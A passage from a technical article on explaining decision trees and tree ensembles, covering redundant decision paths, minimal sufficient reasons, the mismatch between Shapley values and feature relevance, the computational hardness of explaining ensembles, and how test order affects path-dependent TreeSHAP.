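| car (ratings of cars) | 22 | 86% | 89% | 45% |
| mushroom (edible or poisonous) | 20 | 80% | 44% | 24% |
| compas (rearrest) | 39 | 17% | 8% | 17% |
| pendigits (handwritten digits) | 61 | 0% | 0% | – |

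The results differ widely between datasets. The pendigits tree may have no redundancy because it distinguishes ten digits, so letting any feature vary tends to allow a path to another digit. The fourth column counts every possible combination of feature values equally, even those absent from the data, so it doesn't show how many real people or cars would get an unnecessarily long explanation.

More can be removed from paths in deeper trees. In a tree 48 tests deep, trained on thyroid data with a different program, one path had a length of 40, and its minimal reasons had five or six features. Long paths from this program often test the same feature several times, so part of the reduction comes from merging those tests.

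Optimising a tree for size does not keep unnecessary features out of its paths. In published trees from two optimal sparse methods, GOSDT and its predecessor OSDT, between 55% and 75% of the paths contained an unnecessary feature. One tree for tic-tac-toe positions has a path that tests five squares, although having an x in two of them, the top right and bottom right, is enough to determine the prediction. All 24 trees that Izza and colleagues list from textbooks, surveys and similar publications also had at least one path with an unnecessary feature.

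Redundancy arises because a node applies the same test to every input that reaches it, even if some could be classified without it. In the tree about posts, the thread test settles the prediction for new threads, but it is also applied to follow-ups by known authors. Testing the author before the thread would shorten that path and lengthen another. The tree would then test the author of a short post that starts a new thread, though the prediction would be "read" whoever wrote it. The fever-first tree also has a redundant path. For a patient with only a fever, it tests for both symptoms, though the absence of a cough is sufficient for the prediction.

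For some functions, every decision tree has paths with more tests than are needed to guarantee the prediction. Suppose the risk is high if a patient has at least one of m symptoms. If the symptom tested at the root is present, the risk is high. If it is absent, the same problem remains with one symptom fewer. Every correct tree that never repeats a test is therefore a chain of tests. A patient whose only symptom comes last in the chain goes through all m tests, even though that symptom alone guarantees a high risk. Since m can be any number, a path can be longer than a minimal reason by any factor.

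The proof concerns the worst path, which in this example applies to only one combination of symptoms. If each symptom is independently present in half of the patients, half of the patients leave the chain after one test, and the average number of tests is just under two. The experiments on real datasets are better evidence that redundancy matters in practice.

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations. They worry that an unnecessary condition could distract a doctor from the symptoms that decided a diagnosis, but they did not test this on doctors. A path with an unnecessary test still accurately records the tree's procedure and guarantees the prediction. Readers need the whole path to see why the program requested a piece of information or where an incorrect entry affected the calculation, but the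 minimal reason better shows what the prediction depended on. Finding the minimal reason is so fast that a program can show both.

### An irrelevant feature with the largest score

The group calls a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. While checking how accurately the SHAP software calculates Shapley values, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*) noticed that even exact Shapley values could be zero for relevant features and non-zero for irrelevant ones.

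*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives a full example. Its decision tree has four yes-or-no features and outputs 1 only if x₁ is 0 and exactly one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ is 1. The tree works like an alarm with a mute switch, x₁, and three sensors, which sounds if it is not muted and exactly one sensor is active. The input in the example is (0, 0, 0, 0), so the alarm is not muted, no sensor is active, and the output is 0.

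The alarm stays silent when all three sensors are inactive, whether or not it is muted. If any sensor is free to change, the alarm could sound. The three sensor values are therefore the only minimal sufficient reason for the silence, and the mute switch is irrelevant.

To calculate the Shapley values, Marques-Silva and Huang use the conditional value function and treat all 16 combinations of feature values as equally likely.

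| Sensors known to be inactive | Average output, mute switch unknown | Average output, alarm known not to be muted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1875 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order of the four features, the mute switch is equally likely to come after zero, one, two or three sensors. Its Shapley value is therefore the mean of the last column, about 0.172. The four scores must add up to −0.1875, the output minus the overall average, so each sensor gets about −0.120. The irrelevant mute switch has the largest score in absolute value.

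Because the scores have opposite signs, the positive one could mean that the switch's value counts against the actual prediction. Knowing that the alarm is not muted does make it more likely to sound. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because the switch neither helps to fix the output at 0 nor could change it. They also found cases where an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one with a score of the same sign.

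*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an even simpler example, a regression tree that outputs 1 if x₁ is 1. Otherwise it outputs 1.5 if x₂ is 1 and −0.5 if x₂ is 0. For the input (1, 1), the value of x₁ alone guarantees the output of 1. But learning x₁ first raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, while learning it after x₂ lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. The two changes cancel, so x₁ gets a Shapley value of 0 and x₂ gets 0.25. Path attribution would give the whole 0.25 to x₁, since the path never tests x₂.

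### How common the mismatch is

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. Their percentages include a function if the problem occurs for at least one of its 16 inputs. Dividing their counts by the total of 1,048,544 inputs gives the much lower figures in the last column.

| Mismatch | Functions affected | Inputs affected |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 74.6% |
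| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score | 1.90% | 0.16% |

The case illustrated by the alarm is therefore rare, occurring in about one input in 630. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one much more often. The list includes every possible pattern of outputs, so most of these functions look nothing like a trained model. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the rare case can occur with any number of features from four upwards, but this does not establish how often it occurs.

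*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) provides better evidence of how often this happens, using two published decision trees. In a nine-feature tree for medical diagnosis, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 151 of the 768 possible inputs (19.7%). In a tree that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe, this happened for 82 of 486 (16.8%). These figures again weight every combination of values equally, so the rates among real patients or fruit could be higher or lower.

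One input to the diagnostic tree shows why such cases arise. The patient's age, together with either the information about vomiting or the type of area where the patient lives, is enough to determine the diagnosis. Petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin) appear in neither reason, but their absence has a score of −0.143, while vomiting and area have 0.045 each. In this tree, the presence of petechiae would guarantee the same diagnosis by itself. Learning that a patient has none therefore makes the diagnosis less likely on average, even though this patient's other features are enough to determine it.

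### Guarantees and average influence

The natural reply is that a Shapley value measures a feature's average influence on the output, while relevance concerns which feature values can guarantee that output. "The alarm is not muted" is a poor explanation of why the alarm is silent, but it is useful to someone who does not yet know about the sensors. The mute switch's score doesn't violate the missingness condition, because the switch changes the value function in three of the four rows of the table.

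Huang and Marques-Silva answer this reply by saying that an irrelevant feature ought to have no importance, whatever the method. They support this by proving that the smallest sets of changes that would alter a prediction never involve an irrelevant feature. The proof makes relevance easier to understand, but it adds little independent support, because such a set of changes is the same thing as a contrastive reason. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) uses "misleading" in a technical sense, for scores that are nonzero for an irrelevant feature or zero for a relevant one. The group has proved that Shapley values can be misleading in this sense, but whether they mislead people depends on how people read them.

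There is some reason to think that people read SHAP scores as the group fears. Marques-Silva and Huang quote an early paper on Shapley explanations, which says that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. A reader could easily apply this to the mute switch, which has no influence on whether the alarm sounds when all the sensors are inactive. SHAP plots also rank features by the size of their scores, and in the diagnostic tree the ranking would direct a doctor to the petechiae before the vomiting. Létoffé and colleagues quote other researchers who defend SHAP by pointing to its record in published discoveries and its more than 34,000 citations. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity is no evidence of rigour, and they want scientists to reassess the main conclusions of studies that relied on SHAP.

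### Scores based on sufficiency

The group does not reject Shapley's formula itself. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the mismatches entirely to the value function, and the proposed correction is to replace the average output with a test of sufficiency:

v(S) = 1 if the features in S are a sufficient reason, and 0 otherwise.

A feature then gets credit in the orders where learning its value completes a guarantee. In the alarm example, learning the last of the three sensor values completes the guarantee, so each sensor gets 1/3 and the mute switch gets 0. The scores for the fever-and-cough tree are below, with fever first in each pair.

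| Patient | Minimal sufficient reasons | Ordinary Shapley values | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | fever with cough | +30, +30 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Fever only | no cough | +10, −30 | 0, 1 |
| Cough only | no fever | −30, +10 | 1, 0 |
| Neither | no fever; no cough | −10, −10 | 1/2, 1/2 |

For the patient with only a fever, the correction removes the +10 for the fever, which had no bearing on the guarantee, but it also removes information that the ordinary values contain. The corrected scores are never negative and always add up to 1, so the patient with both symptoms and the patient with neither get identical scores, although their outputs are 80 and 0. The scores would also stay the same if the highest output were 8 instead of 80. Such scores suit a model that chooses between classes with no natural order, where an average output would make little sense, but they don't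 show how much a symptom added to a risk score. For models with numerical outputs, the user must also decide how large a change in the output counts as a different prediction.

No known method calculates the corrected scores exactly in polynomial time. Létoffé and colleagues estimated them by sampling, using a program called nuSHAP, and compared its rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets. They measured agreement among the top five features on a scale from 0 to 1, with extra weight on the highest places. Average agreement was 0.84 on a small dataset about irises, 0.37 on adult and close to zero on several others. They describe the results overall as essentially no correlation, which does not fit the iris result. The low figures elsewhere show that the choice of value function matters a great deal in practice, but not which ranking serves users better.

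### Inputs that cannot exist

A sufficient reason has to hold for every conceivable input, including impossible ones. A car-hire company, for example, might use a tree that refuses anyone under 16 and accepts everyone else who has a driving licence. For an adult with a licence, the minimal reason includes both age and licence, because the tree would refuse a ten-year-old with a licence. But if nobody under 16 has a licence, the licence alone is enough, and the logical method has included a feature that a sensible person would leave out. The requirement also makes no distinction between a set of values that fixes the prediction in all but one very strange case and a set that fixes almost nothing.

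Izza and colleagues partly solve this problem by translating the search for a reason into a set of logical rules, to which a user can add facts about the world, such as "anyone with a licence is at least 16". As long as the added facts are simple if-then rules like this one, finding a minimal reason still takes only polynomial time. But someone has to write the rules, and a strict rule cannot express a tendency, such as most patients with a fever also having a cough.

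Another option is to check sufficiency only against a sample, such as the training data, as nuSHAP does for complex models. This excludes impossible inputs if the sample consists of real cases, but the guarantee then covers only the cases in the sample. It can also make a reason trivially easy to find. If only one applicant in the data has an income of exactly $41,237, that income alone counts as a sufficient reason, because no other case in the sample can contradict it. A guarantee over all inputs avoids this problem, but checking it takes much more computation for an ensemble than for a single tree.

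## Do paths still explain when there are hundreds of trees?

An ensemble's decision paths record its calculation as exactly as a single tree's path does. Someone with all 500 paths from the household-income model could recalculate the raw score by hand, or find every tree that used a mistyped age. The difficulty is the length of the list, which can run to 3,000 tests.

Tests on the same feature can be merged, though. "Age over 30", "age over 42" and "age not over 60" become "age between 42 and 60". The paths merge into at most one interval per numerical feature, however many trees there are. How much this list of intervals explains depends on how narrow they are and how many of them a reader could ignore.

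### Direct reasons

Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2022), in *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations*, call the combined tests a direct reason. In a forest that takes a vote, the direct reason contains the tests on the paths of all the trees that voted for the winning class. Any other input that passes these tests gets the same votes from those trees, which form a majority, so it gets the same class however the other trees vote. In a boosted model every tree adds to the score, so the direct reason contains the tests on the input's path through every tree and guarantees exactly the same score.

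Like a single path, a direct reason can contain unnecessary conditions. In the team's example, three trees recognise Cattleya orchids from four features (fragrant flowers, large flowers, one or two leaves, and sympodial growth). Sympodial plants grow a new shoot each season from the base of the last. For a plant with all four features, the direct reason lists all four, but fragrance and sympodial growth are enough. When a plant has these two, one tree always votes for Cattleya, and at least one of the other two does as well, depending on the remaining features. No single path shows this, because the guarantee depends on how the votes combine.

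For numerical predictions, the length of a reason also depends on how much precision the reader wants. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Abductive Explanations for Boosted Regression Trees*, describe a model that offers a loan of $2,000 to a married, self-employed applicant who earns $2,200 a month. The applicant's three paths combine into a reason with three conditions, which are an income between $2,000 and $3,000, self-employment and marriage. If the reader will accept any loan within $250 of the prediction, the reason can omit either marriage or the upper limit on income. If the margin is $500, an income above $2,000 is enough.

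### How far they can be shortened

For forests, the 2022 paper proposes a compromise called a majoritary reason, a set of feature values that guarantees the votes of more than half of the trees, with each tree checked separately. The program tries to drop the features one at a time, and checking single trees keeps each step quick. The result always guarantees the prediction but may contain features that a minimal sufficient reason would not. For the orchid, every majoritary reason has three features instead of two.

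Audemard and colleagues tested these reasons on 15 datasets, with 250 predictions from each and a ten-minute limit per explanation. The program found the smallest sufficient reason for only ten predictions, all from the COMPAS data. Finding a minimal one, which need not be the smallest, was usually much faster. Majoritary reasons were generally slightly shorter than these minimal reasons, although in theory there is always a sufficient reason at least as short as any majoritary one. The comparison favoured majoritary reasons because the team kept the shortest result from 50 random orders, while the program for sufficient reasons did not minimise length.

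*Computing Improved Explanations for Random Forests* (Bounia and Setitra, 2025) reports the lengths of reasons for 20 datasets. On average across them, a direct reason had 66 tests, a majoritary reason 59 and the smallest majoritary reason 29. Bounia and Setitra kept the forests small to make the search manageable, and finding the smallest reason took 0.02 to 22 seconds, depending on the dataset. Direct reasons were longest on the gina dataset, where they shrank from 183 tests to 97.

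These counts treat every threshold as a separate test, which makes some reasons look longer than they are. The haberman dataset, about survival after breast-cancer surgery, has only three numerical features. Its direct reasons averaged 57 tests, but merging them would leave at most six conditions, a lower and an upper limit for each feature.

The 2023 experiments on boosted trees merged the tests. Each model had 100 trees with up to 31 leaves each. The team explained 100 predictions per dataset and allowed the score to move by a set percentage of the widest range the leaf values could conceivably produce.

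| Dataset | Conditions in the direct reason | After shortening, ±0.5% | After shortening, ±2.5% | Average time at ±0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 s |
| Bicycle rentals, hourly | 11.2 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 1.5 s |
| Steel industry energy use | 11.2 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 s |
| Red wine quality | 21.4 | 21.2 | 19.9 | 2.2 s |
| Credit-card fraud | 39.9 | 25.7 | 18.8 | 216 s |
| House prices | 62.2 | 49.5 | 33.9 | 5.9 s |

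The averages cover only the searches that finished within 15 minutes. For credit-card fraud, 4 of the 100 searches ran out of time at the narrower margin and 90 did at the wider one. On a dataset of video-game statistics with 112 features, 98 ran out of time even at the narrower margin.

A hundred paths through the bicycle model therefore reduce to fewer than four conditions, which anyone can read. The wine model has 11 features, so a merged reason can have at most 22 conditions, and even the shortened reasons had about 21. Such a reason tells the user little more than that wines with similar measurements get similar scores. Audemard and colleagues argue that a long reason reflects the model rather than a fault in the method, since it shows that the prediction depends on many features. Here the complexity also did little for accuracy, as the wine model accounted for only 42% of the variance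 in new data.

For boosted classifiers, *Computing Abductive Explanations for Boosted Trees* (Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, 2023) introduced the tree-specific explanation, a kind of reason that is quicker to compute. With some features fixed, the program finds the leaf least favourable to the predicted class that each tree can still reach, and adds up the values of these leaves. If even this total gives the same class, the fixed features are sufficient. The explanations are always correct but can be longer than necessary, because the program may combine leaves that no single case could reach together, such as one that requires an age under 30 and another that requires an age over 50. Documentation from CRIL, the French laboratory where the method originated, describes these explanations as much easier to compute than minimal sufficient reasons. The program for regression uses a similar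 check to discard the features it can before it starts the slow, exact search.

### Why an ensemble is harder to explain than a tree

For a single tree, checking a sufficient reason takes polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the tree's size. For an ensemble, the program must also work out which combinations of leaves across the trees a single input could reach.

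Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, compare the difficulty of five questions about a prediction.

| Question | One tree | Ensemble that votes |
|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| What is the fewest features whose change could alter the prediction? | polynomial | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
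| What share of the inputs with these feature values get the same prediction? | polynomial | #P-complete |
| What are the Shapley values for the predicted class? | polynomial | #P-hard |

A problem is in NP if one well-chosen example is enough to confirm a "yes" quickly, and in coNP if one is enough to confirm a "no" quickly. A single input that fits a proposed reason but gets a different prediction proves that the reason is not sufficient. To confirm that a reason is sufficient, a program has to rule out every such input. The hardest problems in a class are called "complete". NP-complete and coNP-complete problems can't be solved in polynomial time unless P = NP, which few researchers believe.

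Problems in #P ask how many solutions there are, which is at least as hard as asking whether there is one. For problems in Σ₂ᵖ, confirming a correctly guessed answer can itself require solving a coNP problem. The complexity gap in the third row therefore needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, namely that Σ₂ᵖ is larger than NP. Audemard and colleagues had stated this result for forests in 2022, but Bassan and colleagues found a gap in the proof and supplied a new proof.

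A simple construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a list of n conditions, such as "fever, no cough and no rash".

1. For each condition, build a tree that votes yes if an input meets it and no otherwise.
2. Add n − 1 trees that always vote yes.
3. The forest now has 2n − 1 trees, so a yes needs n votes. It always has n − 1 of them, so it outputs yes whenever an input meets at least one condition.

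This forest outputs yes for every input exactly when the list covers every possible case. Checking this is coNP-complete even if each condition mentions only three features, so the problem remains hard even when each tree needs at most three tests.

Some explanations are easier to compute when there are fewer trees. A program can try every way of picking one leaf from each tree, check whether any input could reach all the chosen leaves, and compute the vote. With k trees of m leaves each, there are mᵏ combinations. Three trees with 64 leaves each give 262,144, which is easy to check, but 500 such trees give about 10⁹⁰³. For any fixed number of trees, the running time is polynomial in the number of leaves, but the exponent grows with the number of trees. Bassan and colleagues show that no method can avoid this growth unless the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are equal, which is thought unlikely.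 The smallest sufficient reason is hard to find even for one tree.

They conclude that a few deep trees are better for explanation than many shallow ones. If a model has 512 leaves in total, two trees of 256 leaves give 65,536 combinations of one leaf from each tree, while 64 trees of eight give about 6 × 10⁵⁷. This advice doesn't account for accuracy, and boosting usually relies on many trees. Models designed to be read, such as the short sums of trees that FIGS produces, are small enough to benefit.

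These results measure how much work a computer must do in the worst case, which can differ from what a person finds hard. By this measure, a vote between two linear models is already hard to explain, although a person could read both formulas in full, and an ensemble of neural networks is no harder to explain than one network. Worst cases may also be rare in practice. The search that Bassan and colleagues prove hard in general took a few seconds for most of the 100-tree models in the table of boosted trees.

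### The raw score and the class vote

TreeSHAP can explain a prediction from 1,000 trees in a fraction of a second. It explains the raw score, which is a sum over the trees, so it can process one tree at a time. The last row of the complexity table concerns a different output, because Bassan and colleagues consider the class that wins the vote. The winning class is not a sum over the trees, so the same method does not apply. Bassan and colleagues also assume that the features are independent, so the difficulty does not come from correlated features.

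Suppose three trees each test for a different symptom, A, B or C, and vote "high risk" if the patient has it. Each symptom occurs in half of patients, independently of the others. The table gives the Shapley values for the number of high-risk votes and for the final class, where high risk counts as 1 and low risk as 0.

| Patient's symptoms | Number of votes (A, B, C) | Final class (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
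| A, B and C | +1/2, +1/2, +1/2 | +1/6, +1/6, +1/6 |
| A and B only | +1/2, +1/2, −1/2 | +1/3, +1/3, −1/6 |

Symptom A adds half a vote for both patients, because its tree votes the same way each time. Its score for the class is twice as high for the second patient as for the first, because the second would be classed as low risk without the symptom. Calculating that score requires considering all the trees together. Using only the averaged probabilities, as scikit-learn's forests do, would keep the output a sum and the calculation fast.

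Sufficient reasons for classifiers usually guarantee only the predicted class, as in the definition for boosted trees in *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026). A reason can therefore still hold when the model's confidence drops sharply. If changes to other features lowered the raw score from 3 to 0.1, the probability would fall from 95% to 52%, but the class would stay the same. A SHAP plot and a sufficient reason for the same prediction may describe different outputs, so they can conflict without either being wrong.

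Sufficient reasons are still hard to compute for the raw score. Audemard and colleagues prove that checking whether a summed score stays within a given interval is also coNP-complete. Shapley values are built from averages, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. But a guarantee depends on the lowest and highest possible scores, and the ensemble's lowest score can be well above the sum of its trees' lowest scores, because there may be no single input that gives every tree its lowest score.

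### A forest as a weighted average of training cases

A forest that predicts a quantity has another exact description, which needs no list of tests. Because the leaves and the forest both take averages, the prediction is a weighted average of training outcomes:

prediction(x) = Σ wᵢ(x) × yᵢ, where wᵢ(x) = (1/T) × Σₜ [ 1 / nₜ(x) if case i shares x's leaf in tree t, and 0 otherwise ].

Here yᵢ is the outcome of training case i, T is the number of trees, and nₜ(x) is the number of training cases in the leaf that x reaches in tree t. If the trees are trained on bootstrap samples, a case is counted once for each time it appears in the tree's sample.

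A small forest consists of the fever-first and cough-first trees, each trained on four patients, one with each combination of symptoms. A new patient has only a fever. In the fever-first tree, this patient shares a leaf with the fever-only training patient alone. In the cough-first tree, the "no cough" leaf also contains the training patient with neither symptom. The fever-only training patient therefore gets a weight of 3/4, and the one with neither symptom gets 1/4. Both had an outcome of 0, so the prediction is 0.

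This description lets a doctor look up the patients behind a prediction and judge whether they resemble the new one. It does not show which features made them similar, and the list of patients can be as unwieldy as the list of tests. In a forest of 500 trees with one training case per leaf, up to 500 cases can have weight. A case's weight also does not show how the prediction would change if that case were missing from the data, because the trees might then split differently.

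The formula also works for forests that average class probabilities, but not for those that take a vote. A model boosted on squared error can also be written as a weighted sum of outcomes if its splits are held fixed. But later trees correct the errors of earlier ones, so a training case can have a negative weight even if it never shares a leaf with the input. Such cases are hard to present as the input's neighbours.

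### How long a reason can people use?

Bounia and Setitra judge length by the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can hold seven items in memory, give or take two. By that standard, the smallest majoritary reasons were short enough on average for only 2 of the 20 datasets. But readers don't need to memorise an explanation, because they can look back at it, and merging repeated tests would shorten many of the reasons.

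The experiments on direct, majoritary and sufficient reasons measured length and computing time. They did not test whether shorter reasons helped people predict or check a model, so they don't show how many trees or conditions readers can follow. Audemard and colleagues propose working with expert users on a specific application, where users could choose the margin of error and see how the reason changes.

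Bounia and Setitra made reasons considerably shorter still by relaxing the guarantee. A set of feature values must still preserve the votes of more than half of the trees, but each of those trees only has to keep its vote for a chosen share of the possible inputs with those values, such as 70%. This percentage applies to each tree, and the forest as a whole can be less reliable. Suppose that two of three trees each keep their vote for 75% of inputs and fail on different quarters, while the third always votes against them. The forest then keeps its prediction for only half of the inputs.

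## Should an explanation depend on the tree's structure or only on its outputs?

Swapping the two tests in the fever-and-cough tree changes every patient's decision path but no patient's score. Implementation invariance requires two models that give the same output for every possible input to receive the same explanation, so the swap should not change the explanation. LIME and KernelSHAP meet this requirement, apart from sampling noise, because they work only from outputs. Interventional TreeSHAP reads the trees to save time, but its attributions still depend only on the outputs and the background dataset. Decision paths and path attribution fail the requirement by design.

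Path-dependent TreeSHAP is the disputed case. It gives the same scores for both versions of the fever-and-cough tree, but only because the symptoms in those data are independent. In the earlier population, where the two symptoms usually occur together, the scores differ between the trees. For a patient with only a fever, the fever gets +16 and the missing cough −48 in the fever-first tree, compared with +4 and −36 in the cough-first tree. The fever-first scores match the conditional Shapley values calculated earlier for this patient, and the cough-first scores match the interventional ones.

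### Two lending models with the same outputs

Changing the order of the tests can also change which feature ranks highest. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, by researchers at the US lender Discover, gives an example with two unnamed features. The example is easier to follow if the features are an applicant's income and debt and the output is a credit score.

| Applicant | Share of applicants | Score |
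|---|---|---|
| Low debt, low income | 33% | 2.03 |
| Low debt, high income | 1% | 2.03 |
| High debt, low income | 27% | 1 |
| High debt, high income | 39% | 2 |

One tree tests debt first and tests income only if the debt is high. The other tests income first and then debt in both branches. The two trees give every applicant the same score.

The training data give little reason to choose one tree over the other. Before any split, the mean squared error is 0.203. Splitting on debt lowers it to 0.160 and splitting on income lowers it to 0.158, so with unlimited data the algorithm would always start with income. With a sample of 1,000 applicants, it would still start with debt about a third of the time because of sampling variation.

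An applicant with high debt and low income has a score of 1, which is 0.74 below the average. The upper half of the table gives the average output that each method uses when only some of the features are known, and the lower half gives the resulting Shapley values. The last column is based on the assumption that only the difference between high and low matters.

| | Path-dependent, debt-first tree | Path-dependent, income-first tree | Interventional, both trees | Conditional, both trees |
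|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 1.74 | 1.74 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Only income known | 1.35 | 1.57 | 1.35 | 1.57 |
| Only debt known | 1.59 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.59 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score for income | −0.490 | −0.287 | −0.395 | −0.382 |
| Score for debt | −0.250 | −0.453 | −0.345 | −0.358 |
| Income minus debt | −0.24 | +0.17 | −0.05 | −0.02 |

With path-dependent TreeSHAP, income lowers the score most in the debt-first tree, and debt lowers it most in the income-first tree. The interventional values are the same for both trees, as are the conditional values, and both methods weight income and debt almost equally. The reversal affects the 27% of applicants with high debt and low income. For everyone else, the path-dependent values differ between the two trees but rank the features in the same order.

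### Where the difference comes from

Each path-dependent column in the table takes one average from the interventional column and one from the conditional column. Suppose only the applicant's low income is known. In the debt-first tree, the algorithm starts at the test on debt, which is unknown, so it averages the two branches using the shares for all applicants, 34% with low debt and 66% with high debt. In the income-first tree, the algorithm first moves to the low-income branch, where 55% of the training applicants have low debt, so it uses that share instead.

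Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022), in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*, trace the problem to how the algorithm averages the branches of a split, which treats the tested feature as independent of the features whose values are known. The counts account for a known feature only if the tree tested that feature higher up. If all the features are independent, the path-dependent values equal the interventional ones. Otherwise, they need not approach either the interventional or the conditional values, however much training data there is.

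The interventional calculation also needs the share of all applicants who have a low income, which is 60%. This share can't be calculated from the debt-first tree's counts, because that tree never tests the income of applicants with low debt. The income-first tree has a leaf for each of the four groups, so adding two of its counts gives the 60%. CatBoost builds all its trees this way, with the same test at every node of a given depth. The Discover researchers used this to calculate interventional values from the leaf counts alone, with the whole training set as the background. For a CatBoost model with 1,000 trees and 10 million training cases from particle physics, the preparation took 51 seconds, and explaining 100 cases then took 0.07 seconds.

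*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the order of a tree's tests changes the sign of a feature's score. The model outputs 10 if two features are both low or both high, and −5 otherwise. In the data, 20% of cases have two low values, 60% have two high values, and 10% have each of the mixed combinations, so the average output is 7. The output for a case with two low values is 3 above the average, and this difference is divided between the features. They are interchangeable in both the function and the data, so each should get 1.5, as it does with interventional SHAP values. Path-dependent TreeSHAP gives 4.25 to whichever feature the tree tests first and −1.25 to the other.

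They also trained XGBoost models on 96 public datasets to look for differences in practice. For each model, they estimated the average size of the main effects and interactions, once with the path-dependent method and once with the full background data. In 33 datasets, estimates for leading effects differed by more than 30%. They compared these effects rather than SHAP scores, which are sums of such effects. A small background dataset also causes errors. With 50 background cases, differences of this size appeared in 18 datasets, and with 100 cases, in nine.

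People usually accept the path-dependent version because it is faster. On a small model of 20 trees, with 8,000 cases to explain and the same 8,000 as background, the SHAP library's interventional method took 295 seconds and the path-dependent method took 0.09 seconds. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues propose a method that took 1.26 seconds. It passes the background cases down each tree once and reuses the stored results for every explanation. This takes a lot of memory for deep trees, but for shallow boosted trees it removes most of the path-dependent method's speed advantage.

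### The case for letting structure count

If the aim is to explain the function, these differences are a defect. Each applicant gets the same score from both lending models, so an explanation that attributes the score to income in one model and debt in the other reflects a difference that has no effect on anyone's score.

Someone who wants to explain the model's procedure should expect the tree's structure to matter. Campbell, Roder and colleagues (2021) argue in *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* that a feature should get a score of zero for any prediction the model made without using it. Neither version of TreeSHAP meets this condition. In the earlier example of a patient with neither symptom, both versions give −10 to the cough, which the fever-first tree never tests for that patient.

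Their alternative, called Eject, uses a value function that never leaves the decision path:

1. Give every node the average outcome of its training cases.
2. For a given set of known features, follow the input's path from the root.
3. Stop at the first node that tests an unknown feature and return that node's average. If there is no such node, return the value of the leaf.
4. Calculate Shapley values from these results.

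In the fever-first tree, a patient with neither symptom then gets −20 for the missing fever and 0 for the missing cough, which matches the path. For a patient with both symptoms, the value is 20 when nothing is known or when only the cough is known, because the root tests for a fever. It is 40 when only the fever is known and 80 when both are. Fever therefore gets +40 and cough +20.

Path attribution gives this patient the opposite scores, +20 for fever and +40 for cough, although it also uses only the decision path. The tree's procedure consists of two tests, each of which sent the patient toward the leaf worth 80, but it does not determine how to divide the 60 points between them. Someone who wants a record of the procedure can use the path itself, but converting that record into scores requires a choice that the procedure does not justify.

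Campbell and colleagues show that TreeSHAP can give a lot of credit to features that played no part in a prediction. They trained a forest of 10,000 trees on the activity of 12,770 genes to predict whether breast cancer would return within two years. For some patients, genes that no tree tested on that patient's path got scores as large as the average score for all genes. These scores would mislead a doctor who wants to know which measurements the forest used for a particular patient. They might not mislead a doctor who wants to know which genes the model generally relies on, since such a gene could have affected the prediction if another measurement had been different.

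In their experiments, the two versions of TreeSHAP differed little from each other compared with how much they differed from Eject. On their data, the choice of TreeSHAP version therefore mattered much less than whether a method used information beyond the decision path. This seems hard to reconcile with the result on 33 of the 96 datasets, although the two studies measured different things. The effect of test order on path-dependent TreeSHAP probably varies with how strongly the features are correlated.

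Eject also fails implementation invariance. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* gives two equivalent trees for which Eject ranks the features differently. Eject's supporters can accept this because they want to explain the procedure, which differs between the two trees. Users of path-dependent TreeSHAP don't have this defence. Its scores change with the order of the tests, but they also credit tests that the tree never ran on the input, so they describe neither the function nor the procedure accurately.

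### When two features carry the same information

Interventional and conditional Shapley values both satisfy implementation invariance, but they can disagree. The disagreement is clearest when one feature is an exact copy of another. Suppose x₁ is 0 in half of all cases and 1 in the other half, x₂ always equals x₁, and the model outputs x₁ without using x₂. The average output is 0.5. When both features are 1, the output is 1, so the Shapley values of the two features must sum to 0.5.

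When only x₂ is known to be 1, a conditional value function sets x₁ to 1 as well and returns 1, while an interventional one draws x₁ from the background data and returns 0.5. The conditional Shapley values are therefore 0.25 for each feature, and the interventional ones are 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

Researchers often call interventional values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data", though Campbell and colleagues reverse these labels. A feature that the model ignores always has an interventional value of zero, but it can have a nonzero conditional value because conditional values also count information that reaches the model through other features.

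The difference matters when looking for discrimination. If x₁ were a person's neighbourhood and x₂ their race, the interventional score for race would be zero, because changing the race in the record would not change the output. The conditional score of 0.25 would show that the output still carries information about race. Kumar and colleagues cite redlining, the practice of denying services to certain neighbourhoods, as a case where an investigator would want to detect such indirect influence. Other researchers consider it paradoxical to credit a feature that the model never uses.

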